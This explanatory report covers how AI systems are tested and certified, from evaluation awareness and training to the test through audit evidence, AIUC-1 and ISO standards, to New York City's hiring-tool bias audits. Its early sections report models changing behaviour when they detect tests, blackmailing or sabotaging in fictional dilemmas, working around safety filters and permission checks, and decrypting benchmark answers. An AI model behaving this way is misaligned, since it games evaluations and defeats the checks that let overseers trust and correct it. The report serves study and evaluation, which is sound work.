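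Evidence about changes in behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a "compliance gap" of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests with varied framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the unaltered requests, 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. If models simply behaved better in tests, they should have complied more often when told the situation was real.

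Here too, the results depended on the judge. Of the 140 framing effects that Nayan and colleagues tested, 21 were significant when a language model judged the responses, but only one was when they used a keyword rule.

Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examined the written reasoning of one open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, on requests from a safety benchmark. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability rather than a test of safety. When the researchers inserted such thoughts into the reasoning, 10 of 11 insertions shifted compliance in the predicted direction.

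Two posts from November 2026 on the forum LessWrong suggest that the effect is growing in Anthropic's models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, using a task on which models tend to cheat. Telling the models in one added sentence that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

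The other post, cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic says almost nothing about what the model would have chosen if it had not recognized the test, so readers cannot tell how much to adjust the audit's results, or in which direction.

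*Value Leakage* (2026) reports the most relevant result for bias testing: telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced their bias in one task. The models' bias favoured their own values and was not against a group of people, but the result is still a reason to keep any mention of testing out of bias-test prompts.

Some evaluators have already held back results for this reason. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it did not report full results from one set of tests because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often said that it recognised them. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of another advanced model because that model so often remarked on being tested.

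The résumé screener is probably less likely than a general assistant to behave differently when tested, because a test résumé can look exactly like a real application. The employer should use real past résumés where it can and send them through the same software as live applications. An invented applicant with a placeholder address is easier for the model to distinguish from a real one. Selection rates from live decisions avoid this problem, which is another reason to repeat the bias test after release.

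### Training to the test

A developer can also train a system on cases that resemble the test. The score then improves, but it may be weak evidence of how the system behaves in other cases.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that show how this happens. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on examples in which an AI system declined the harmful option, which reduced the rate to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons for declining reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

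Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to prevent it.

They then tried training on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. A set one twenty-eighth the size produced the same improvement on the original tests, and the resulting model also did best overall in an audit. Judged by the test scores alone, the two models would have looked equally safe. Audits are limited evidence too, since Anthropic describes such evaluations as only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

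If the red team gives the vendor all 200 attacks, the vendor may add instructions to the prompt that block exactly those attacks and unintentionally leave the underlying weakness in place. The red team can check for this by keeping 50 attacks secret. If the success rate after the fix falls from 20% to zero on the 150 shared attacks but stays at 20% on the 50 secret ones, the vendor has blocked only the attacks it was shown.

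Test material is harder to keep secret when the system can search the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### Faults in the testing software

Sometimes the test is at fault rather than the system. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) looked for such faults in its own work, which checked five safety benchmarks on two small open-weight models by editing the questions. Rewording a question should not change a model's score, while changing its substance should change the score on some benchmarks but not on others.

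Several of their results looked plausible but were wrong. One model's score of 0.99 on a stereotype benchmark appeared to show excellent fairness, but it meant the model had preferred the stereotype almost every time, because the software had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. Another program, which extracted answers from the model's text, could read only 44% of them and counted the rest as wrong. A third fault kept some edits from reaching the model. While fixing it, the researchers introduced a new error, which they found only by inspecting the scores behind individual results.

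They then sorted their ten results, one for each pairing of a model and a benchmark, using a six-point checklist.

| Status | Results |
|---|---|
| Ineligible, because the method did not suit the benchmark | 3 |
| Scoring method not validated | 3 |
| Failed a numerical check | 2 |
| Exploratory | 2 |
| Confirmatory | 0 |

The count of zero confirmatory results is weaker evidence than it seems. Li, Fan and Zhuang had not yet implemented two of the six checks, so no result could have qualified. The study also covers only one team's software. But it does show that a reader who sees only the final figures cannot tell a sound test from a broken one.

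An edit that never reaches the model would be especially misleading in a name-swap test. Suppose the tester changes the name in the applicant database, but the vendor's software takes the name from the résumé file. Apart from random variation, both copies of every résumé will receive the same decision, and the screener will appear perfectly fair. To catch this, the tester can plant a known fault, for example by telling a copy of the screener to deduct 20 points from applicants with women's names. If the test still finds no difference, it is broken.

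### What partial evidence is worth

Developers can point out that imperfect tests have found serious faults. The Claude 4 models were the first that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. Kutasov and colleagues report that this assessment revealed the blackmail problem, among others. The company then changed its safety training.

Different activities also find different faults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the company's own use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and broken permission checks. This and similar behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss a failure with a rate of 0.01% about 90% of the time, so monitoring a large volume of real use was much more likely to find it. An outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment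 to read files it was not supposed to reach.

These cases are a convincing reason to run the tests, but in all of them a test found something. A pass is useful only if it is clear what the test covered. In the same document, Anthropic calls its result on political influence campaigns inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to show differences between capable models and used simulated people as targets.

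The employer can be equally specific by telling applicants that women advanced at 84% of the men's rate among 800 past applicants, that it has not compared age groups or disabled applicants, and that it will repeat the test whenever the version changes. An older applicant would then know that the employer has not checked for age bias, which the phrase "independently tested for bias" would conceal.

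Partial evidence can be worse than none if it replaces a better check. For example, if an employer stops having recruiters read a sample of rejected résumés because its AI screener passed its tests, qualified applicants may be worse off than before the testing began.

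## How auditors judge test results, and what certificates cover

Suppose the employer asks an outside auditor to check its claims about the résumé screener, and provides the selection rates, a red-team report from the vendor and a year of monitoring records. The auditor has to decide whether this evidence justifies the claims, using methods that accountants and internal auditors developed long before AI. The best-known certificates for AI vendors come from the same tradition, and several cover the vendor's procedures rather than its product.

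### What makes evidence good enough

Auditors look for evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it to support the conclusion, and appropriate if it is relevant to the claim and comes from a reliable source. Auditors also need criteria for judging the results and a way to trace each figure back to the records it came from.

The auditor judges the selection rates against the four-fifths threshold in the employer's claim. The auditor should ask for proof, such as a dated test plan, that the employer set this threshold before seeing the results.

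How much evidence is enough, and which evidence is relevant, depends on the claim. Records of 800 applicants can establish that the impact ratio among them was 0.84, but not that the long-run ratio is above 0.80. The rented model's score on a bias benchmark is weak evidence of who gets an interview.

A record's reliability depends on who produced it and who could have changed it. A log that the vendor's software writes automatically is usually better evidence than a summary the vendor wrote for the audit. Results the auditor gets by rerunning the test are better still.

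To check traceability, the auditor can take the figure of 168 women who advanced and ask for the 168 decisions, each with its date, system version and cut-off. The auditor should also pick some applications from the employer's recruitment system and look for them in the spreadsheet. Otherwise the audit could overlook applicants missing from the spreadsheet.

### A red-team report that fails

Suppose the vendor's red-team report is one paragraph long. It states that testers tried to manipulate the screener 300 times in May and succeeded six times. It adds that the vendor has fixed all six faults, and concludes from this that the screener is robust.

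| What the auditor needs | What the report contains | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A pass criterion | The word "robust" | Nobody said beforehand whether a 2% success rate was acceptable |
| A sample that fits the claim | Attacks that the tester chose | The tester may have left out the kinds most likely to work |
| A system version | "The screener", in May | The vendor changed the prompt twice that month |
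| A repeatable result | A count of successes | Without the résumés, settings and judge's rule, nobody can run the test again |

The six successes are still useful if the vendor kept the résumés and the screener's replies. The auditor would reject only the conclusion that the screener is robust.

The vendor could repair much of the report by supplying the full log. The auditor could then regrade a random 30 of the 294 attempts that the judge counted as failures. If the judge was wrong about a tenth of the 294, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. The log would not make up for the missing criterion, so the vendor would have to choose one and run a new test.

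### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors state their conclusions with different levels of confidence. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that an audit report normally provides reasonable assurance, which requires sufficient and appropriate evidence. Some standards also allow a lower level, limited assurance, when the auditor has done less checking or had limited access to evidence.

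The wording of the conclusion usually shows whether the auditor is giving reasonable or limited assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. With reasonable assurance, the auditor might write, "In our opinion, the selection rates met the stated criterion." With limited assurance, the auditor might write that nothing came to light to suggest the rates failed to meet it. Interviewing the vendor's staff and looking for oddities in the spreadsheet could justify the second statement. The first is stronger and would require recalculating the rates and tracing a sample of decisions.

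The level of assurance is separate from the breadth of the claim. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that the ratio was 0.84 among 800 past applicants and no assurance at all about next year's. A vendor that advertises "independent assurance" should therefore state both the level and the claim. (Researchers have proposed separate assurance levels for developers of the most capable models.)

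### Design, operation and performance

Much of an auditor's work concerns controls, which are procedures an organisation commits to follow. For example, the employer might require an analyst to rerun the 500 stored résumés through the screener every month, and a named manager to approve the result or suspend the screener. Gomez and colleagues distinguish a control's design effectiveness from its operational effectiveness, which is whether it works in practice.

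The auditor judges a control's design by asking whether it would catch the problem if everyone followed it. The employer's rule that 95% of decisions must match has a design fault, because the employer can meet it even when women's selection rate falls sharply.

To judge operation, the auditor looks for proof that the analyst and manager did their jobs throughout the period. Suppose they skipped two months out of 12. An auditor who checks three months at random has a 55% chance of missing both skipped months. Checking six months reduces the chance to 23%. With only 12 records, the auditor can reasonably read them all.

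A claim about the screener's behaviour needs test results from the screener itself, because good controls don't guarantee good performance. The analyst and manager could follow a good procedure all year and the screener could still be biased against women, if the manager kept approving poor results. A screener could also work well without any controls, though nobody would know.

*Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, illustrates these kinds of evidence with an AI agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The settings that restrict the agent's payment tools are evidence of design, and records of the tools it has used are evidence of operation. For evidence of performance, an independent tester tries to make the agent issue the refund. AIUC says the financial institution, not the assessor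 or the tool provider, should then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Records an auditor would request

Gomez and colleagues also list evidence that internal auditors could request from a company developing advanced AI. Internal auditors check their own organisation's controls and report to its board. Three entries correspond to bias testing, red-teaming and the period after release.

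| Evidence | Contents | Example of an auditor's check |
|---|---|---|
| Bias testing reports | Results for different demographic groups during development | Did the company deal with the problems before release? |
| Unredacted red-team reports | Raw logs of attacks and the model's responses | Do the fixes address the root cause or only the specific prompts? |
| Production logs | Queries, patterns of access and security events | What do blocked attacks reveal about the attackers and the controls? |

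In the first two checks, the auditor uses a test result to find out what the company did next. A summary that reports only a success rate would not show this, which is a good reason to ask for unredacted logs. The auditor may also need old records. In an illustrative finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company had deleted conversation data under its normal retention rules before anyone could investigate an incident.

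Another check uses cryptography to confirm that the model a company released is the one it tested for safety. A developer could do this with its own model, but an employer that rents a model through a vendor usually cannot.

The list has a gap on drift. Its post-release evidence consists of production logs and incident reports, and its checks on them cover attacks, misuse and failures that someone has already noticed. An auditor who followed it exactly might not notice that a screener had gradually begun to reject more women. The list is illustrative, and the paper does not report trying it at a company.

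### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. The standard calls for the organisation to verify its AI systems and monitor them in use, but the organisation chooses the measures and pass marks. A vendor can therefore obtain a certificate without meeting any particular impact ratio or attack success rate.

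A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the bodies that issue these certificates. IEC (2025) describes it as a supplement to the general rules for certifying management systems, meant to support competence, consistency and reliability. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) links its specific competence criteria to the market being new. The contents list published by ISO/IEC (2025) includes conflicts of interest, auditors' technical knowledge, how long an audit should take, and surveillance after certification, but no heading concerns testing an AI system.

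In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the company chooses whether to include the others. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type II report also covers their operation over a period, often six or 12 months.

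None of the five categories is fairness. Processing integrity, perhaps the closest, concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. A screener could process every résumé exactly as its designers intended and still reject far more women than men.

### Certifying the process

Supporters of process certification can point out that auditors know how to do it. They can read a policy, interview the people responsible and inspect a year of approvals, then apply the same requirements to another company. Supporters can also cite Gomez and colleagues, who judge that audits of governance are the cheapest and remain valid the longest, because reporting lines and decision rights change slowly, while audits of a model's behaviour go out of date fastest. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, but they are plausible for the résumé screener too. A buyer may learn little about version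 2.2 from a red-team result for version 2.1, but a rule that the vendor must retest every version applies to both.

The main objection is that a company can run a good process around a poor system. For example, the vendor could set its own pass mark at an impact ratio of 0.60, test the screener every quarter, get 0.65 each time, and record a manager's approval. An auditor would find that the staff followed the procedure. A careful auditor might question the pass mark, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no figure the vendor has to meet. A buyer who treated the certificate as proof of fair screening would be misled, even though the certificate could be accurate.

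A process certificate is reasonable evidence that the vendor would notice and respond to what it considers a problem. The buyer still needs to see the pass marks and the latest results. The same concern applies to Europe's planned quality-management standard for AI providers.

### AIUC-1 and technical testing

AIUC-1 is a private standard meant to fill this gap by adding tests of the system. It applies to AI agents, which can take actions such as sending messages or making payments. According to AIUC, external auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. The July 2026 release calls for quarterly testing against attacks, and for outside experts to test for harmful outputs at least every three months.

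Red-teaming gets the most attention of the three activities. The standard requires companies to record test cases, methods and outcomes, and to assign someone to fix the faults. Its requirements do not set a maximum attack success rate for the agent.

The standard lists bias as a harmful output, alongside angry responses, offensive content and deception. Testing for bias in this sense might reveal that the résumé screener insults older applicants in the reasons it writes, but not that it advances fewer of them. Fairness checks and monitoring for discriminatory patterns are optional. However, the standard also calls for quarterly tests of any other high-risk outputs the company has identified, so a vendor could include unequal selection rates in the tests by listing them as a risk.

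The standard deals with drift mainly through repeated tests and approval of changes. It suggests formal approval for any change that raises or lowers evaluation performance by 10%. AIUC describes monitoring across risk categories as a control that applies "when selected", so a company may be able to hold the certificate without that monitoring.

A certified company's public summary may be much less informative than its test records. Harvey, a legal AI company, reports in *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* that its agents passed more than 3,000 tests with "zero critical failures". If these were 3,000 independent attempts drawn from the situations that matter, the 95% upper bound on the critical failure rate would be about 0.1%. But the tests were based on 86 risk categories. If they were spread evenly, each category had about 35 tests, and the upper bound for any one category is about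 8%. The summary figure also doesn't show how many lesser failures occurred or what counted as critical.

AIUC-1 is gaining support from the accounting profession. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA and AIUC have launched a joint certification for AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). This widens the range of controls that auditors examine, but SOC 2 adds no measure of fairness.

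| Document | What a reader can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Within the stated scope, the organisation's AI management system met the standard | How well any of its AI systems performs |
| Proof that a certifier follows ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifier met rules on competence, impartiality and audit time | Whether its clients' AI systems work |
| SOC 2 Type II report with a clean opinion | The listed controls were well designed and worked during the stated period | Whether the product is fair, or resists manipulation through a résumé |
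| AIUC-1 certificate | Auditors assessed the controls around a particular agent, and AIUC tested it | Selection rates by group, unless the company added them, and failures that the tests did not cover |

AIUC agrees that certification does not guarantee safety. It also warns that a provider's certificate does not show that a customer has configured the product properly. The employer could buy a certified screener, choose a bad cut-off and produce a selection gap that the certifier never saw.

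### How independent the auditor is

A reader also needs to know whether the auditor was free to report bad news. The main concern in Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The vendor also chooses which agent to certify and which accredited auditor to hire. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

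AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This argument is strongest for harms that lead to insurance claims, such as an unauthorised payment. It is weaker for hiring, since applicants rarely find out that a screener wrongly rejected them.

Separating the auditor's finances from the vendor's would not solve every problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects and using the lowest as the overall grade.

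| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology the auditor shares with the system | Who could alter the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting | The system, which gives its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, with shared tools or hosting | The operator or provider, which controls the logs |
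| 2 | A separate firm that the audited organisation pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Nobody can alter them unnoticed once they are stored, but the provider could invent them beforehand |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI component | Secure hardware or similar methods also reveal invented records |

Suppose the employer hires a consultancy that grades résumés with the same hosted model the screener uses and relies on the vendor's logs. The audit would get a 2 for control, 0 for technology and 1 for records, so its overall grade would be 0. If the vendor refused to name its model, the technology grade could not exceed 1, because Ghanem and Al-Bander do not treat unknown technology as independent.

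One mathematical model estimates how much shared technology weakens an audit. In one example, a company's internal team audits an AI agent with a second agent from the same model family. The model assumes that the first agent misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of those misses have a cause that both agents share. The second agent then catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. If the team reports 60% of what it catches, the audit reveals 5.9% of the missed faults (0.6 × 9.9%). That figure applies to faults that leave a trace in ordinary logs, and the audit reveals none of the faults that require tamper-evident records to detect.

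Under the same assumptions, an outside firm that used the same model family with tamper-evident records would reveal as few as 8.9% of some kinds of missed fault. An internal team with different technology and better records would reveal at least 51.6% of every kind. These percentages are calculated from values the researchers chose, not measured in real audits. With other values they consider, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The result still gives an employer good reason to ask which model an auditor uses, as well as who pays the auditor.

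The overall grade can be misleading on its own, so readers need all three grades. The internal team in that comparison gets a 1 overall, yet in the model it does better than an audit graded 2 in all three respects. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that ISO/IEC 42006 covers only the auditor's impartiality, not shared technology or the integrity of records.

They designed the grades for agents that act with little supervision, and consider a conventional audit enough for a system that only scores applications for a person to decide. The résumé screener falls between these cases because it rejects applicants without involving a recruiter. The employer can avoid shared AI faults fairly cheaply by having people repeat the most important checks.

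A tamper-proof record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe software that collected web pages but stopped reading at about 8.4 million bytes, which cut some pages short. A digital signature on such a record would correctly show that nobody had altered it, even though part of the page was missing. They therefore want each important record to state whether the collection finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. For the résumé screener, this would mean counting the applications the software failed to open, since those applicants may never appear in the selection rates.

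## Hiring law: what New York City's bias audits accept

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues. The city's Local Law 144 specifies who may audit a tool and which figures the audit must contain, but it sets no threshold for those figures at which an employer must stop using the tool.

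### Which tools and which employers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools", which are processes based on machine learning, statistics or AI that produce a simple output, such as a score, and "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits "substantially assist or replace" to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

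The résumé screener fits the first situation because it rejects everyone below the cut-off without involving a recruiter. If recruiters read every résumé and treated the score as one of three equally weighted factors, the law would not cover the same software. In practice, the employer decides which description fits, and outsiders can rarely check the decision.

The law covers jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time, and fully remote jobs attached to such an office. It covers early screening as well as the final choice. The employer, not the vendor, must have the tool audited every year, publish a summary of the audit, and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it uses the tool.

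An auditor cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city has no list of approved auditors, and a vendor may arrange the audit of its own product.

### Rates without a pass mark

The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two. Comparing combinations goes beyond the EEOC's guidelines. For the 800 applicants in the earlier example, the audit would have to show the ratio of 0.72 for Black women as well as the 0.84 for women overall. The required calculations do not cover age or disability.

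The employer then posts a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. The summary must also include the number of applicants of unknown sex or race, but it does not have to include the version tested.

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's answers for employers, confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to audit results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. In a worked example from New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York*, an audit of a "culture fit" score gives a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The rules present the example only to illustrate the calculation.

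That example also uses a different rate. If a tool scores applicants, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Few employers would set their cut-off at the median, and the gap between groups may be much wider at the cut-off they actually use. An employer with 800 applicants, for example, might advance only the top 80.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
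|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 204 of 400 (51%) | 196 of 400 (49%) | 0.96 |
| At or above the cut-off | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 30 of 400 (7.5%) | 0.60 |

The screener produces a score and the cut-off turns it into a decision, so an auditor could plausibly report either row. Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic choice and want audits to show disparities across the whole range of scores.

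### Whose applicants are in the data

The rules prefer historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, but these need not come from the employer that publishes the audit.

| Data | When the employer may rely on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its own historical data | Whenever there is enough | Some applicants' sex or race is unknown |
| Historical data pooled from several employers | If it contributed its own data or has never used the tool | Its own results may disappear in the total |
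| Test data | If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit | The data may not resemble real applicants |

Pooling data from several employers can hide a large disparity at one of them. Suppose other employers contribute 4,600 men and 4,600 women, and the tool advances 50% of the men and 48% of the women. One employer adds its own 400 men and 400 women, of whom 50% and 30% advance. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.60 for that employer but 0.93 for the pool. The employers in a pool may also use different cut-offs and hire for different kinds of job.

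The Department has not defined a statistically significant audit or set requirements for test data, though the summary must explain how the auditor obtained or created the data. Employers may restrict historical data to one region or period if the audit explains why, so an employer could pick a favourable period.

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example of a résumé-screening audit, which covers 2,571 applicants of known sex and race, the only ratio below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80 is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women. The auditor could omit that ratio because the group has only 17 applicants, or 0.7% of the total.

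The exclusion is still defensible. Seven of the 17 women advanced, and if one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. The summary must also justify the omission and give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city has no public collection of these audits, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool for one position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published a report. Some organisations had overwritten the previous year's report, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

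| What the researchers found | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
| Sex or race missing for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| No identifiable date of first use, which the law requires | 86% of audits |
| Test data instead of historical data | 16% of reports |

The first figure does not mean that half the tools were biased, because small groups can produce low ratios by chance. Suppose a tool treats everyone alike and advances half of all applicants, and the auditor divides 800 people evenly among the 14 combinations of sex and race, or about 57 per group. By chance, the highest selection rate will typically be around 61% and the lowest around 39%, a ratio of 0.63. The audit would therefore usually contain a ratio below 0.8 even though the tool is unbiased. All the low ratios in the study came from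 comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, where groups are smaller than in comparisons by sex alone.

Ratios above 1 should be impossible, because the rules divide each group's rate by the highest rate. They arose mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If a small group has a selection rate of 60% and two larger groups have rates of 50% and 42%, the correct ratio for the 42% group is 0.70. An auditor who uses the 50% group as the comparison instead gets 0.84 for the 42% group and 1.20 for the small group.

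The worst problems were in the test data. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, which don't measure how the tool treats real people. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's hiring software that appeared to share some underlying results from historical data. The rules allow pooling, so this may have been legitimate, but readers could not tell how much of the data described any one company's applicants. Some 2024 reports also appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports, so they did not necessarily add new evidence.

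The law sets no pass mark, but one auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its own standards, even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### One hundred applicants of unknown sex

Missing data can matter more than any of the choices above. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far a group's selection rate could move if all the applicants of unknown sex or race belonged to that group. If x applicants are of unknown sex, the women's selection rate lies between these limits:

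- lowest = women who advanced ÷ (women who applied + x)
- highest = (women who advanced + x) ÷ (women who applied + x)

In the running example, 168 of 400 women advanced, and the men's rate was 50%. Suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the screener rejected every one, the women's rate would be 168 ÷ 500, or 33.6%, and the ratio would be 0.67. If all 100 were women and all advanced, the rate would be 268 ÷ 500, or 53.6%, and the ratio 1.07. The published 0.84 could therefore lie anywhere from 0.67 to 1.07. (A figure above 1 means that women advanced more often than men, so under the city's definition the women's ratio would be 1 and the men's 0.93.)

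Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers could test might really have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants probably don't all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. In the running example, 50 of the 100 would then be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.75 (168 ÷ 450, divided by 50%).

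Even the milder version assumes the worst case, in which the screener rejects all 50 women, so neither percentage is the probability that a ratio is below 0.8. The employer can make a better estimate because it knows how many of the 100 advanced. Suppose 46 did, and half of the 100 were women. The true ratio would be below 0.80 only if 15 or fewer of those 46 were women. Based on the rates among the other applicants, we would expect about 21. The law requires audits to publish only the number of applicants of unknown sex or race, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing their results too, partly because this could narrow the range.

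An auditor may not fill in missing data by guessing applicants' sex from their names, because the Department bars inferred demographic data. This avoids errors from wrong guesses but leaves the employer dependent on what applicants choose to disclose.

### Employers that publish nothing

Published audits are also an unrepresentative sample of the tools in use. In *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The study does not conclude that the rest broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool is not covered, or might have an audit it prefers not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

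Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. The highest penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year according to the study. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.60 could help someone bring one. No federal rule protects an employer that publishes a bad result to comply with a local law.

This may help explain why the published figures look good. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. This figure is compatible with 53% of audits having at least one low ratio, because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being low, about 61% of full audits would contain at least one low ratio.

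### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". The Department had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, but the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

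Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, which conducts these bias audits. The 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had already posted audits, so neither review could find an employer that had posted nothing.

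The Department relied mainly on complaints, but few people know enough to complain, because an applicant would have to recognise that an automated tool had screened them and that the law covered it. Complaints could also fail to get through: 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the Department.

In reply, the Department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and pointed to its limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better reviews of bias audits. It declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

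The Department has since become more assertive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and a new research division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the Department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine wants to enforce existing laws against AI companies. These are signs of intent, which are weaker evidence of enforcement than a penalty under Local Law 144 would be.

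The City Council is considering bills that would require AI systems sold in the city to pass outside validation, according to *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026). Local Law 144, by contrast, requires an audit but doesn't require the tool to pass it. The Council has also ordered a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees (New York City Council, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, 2026).

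### The case for publishing anyway

In the law's defense, the public had almost no figures of this kind before 2023. New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first in the nation. Even *Null Compliance*, which is largely critical, credits it with creating a market for auditors and increasing public information about some tools. Gerchick and colleagues could identify the random scores and missing data only because the law made employers publish their audits, and they have released the results as an open dataset.

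Defenders can also argue against requiring every ratio to reach a pass mark of 0.8, because many fair tools would fail by chance in small groups and employers would have more reason to choose favourable data. A minimum group size or a significance test would prevent some of this, but it would also miss real disparities.

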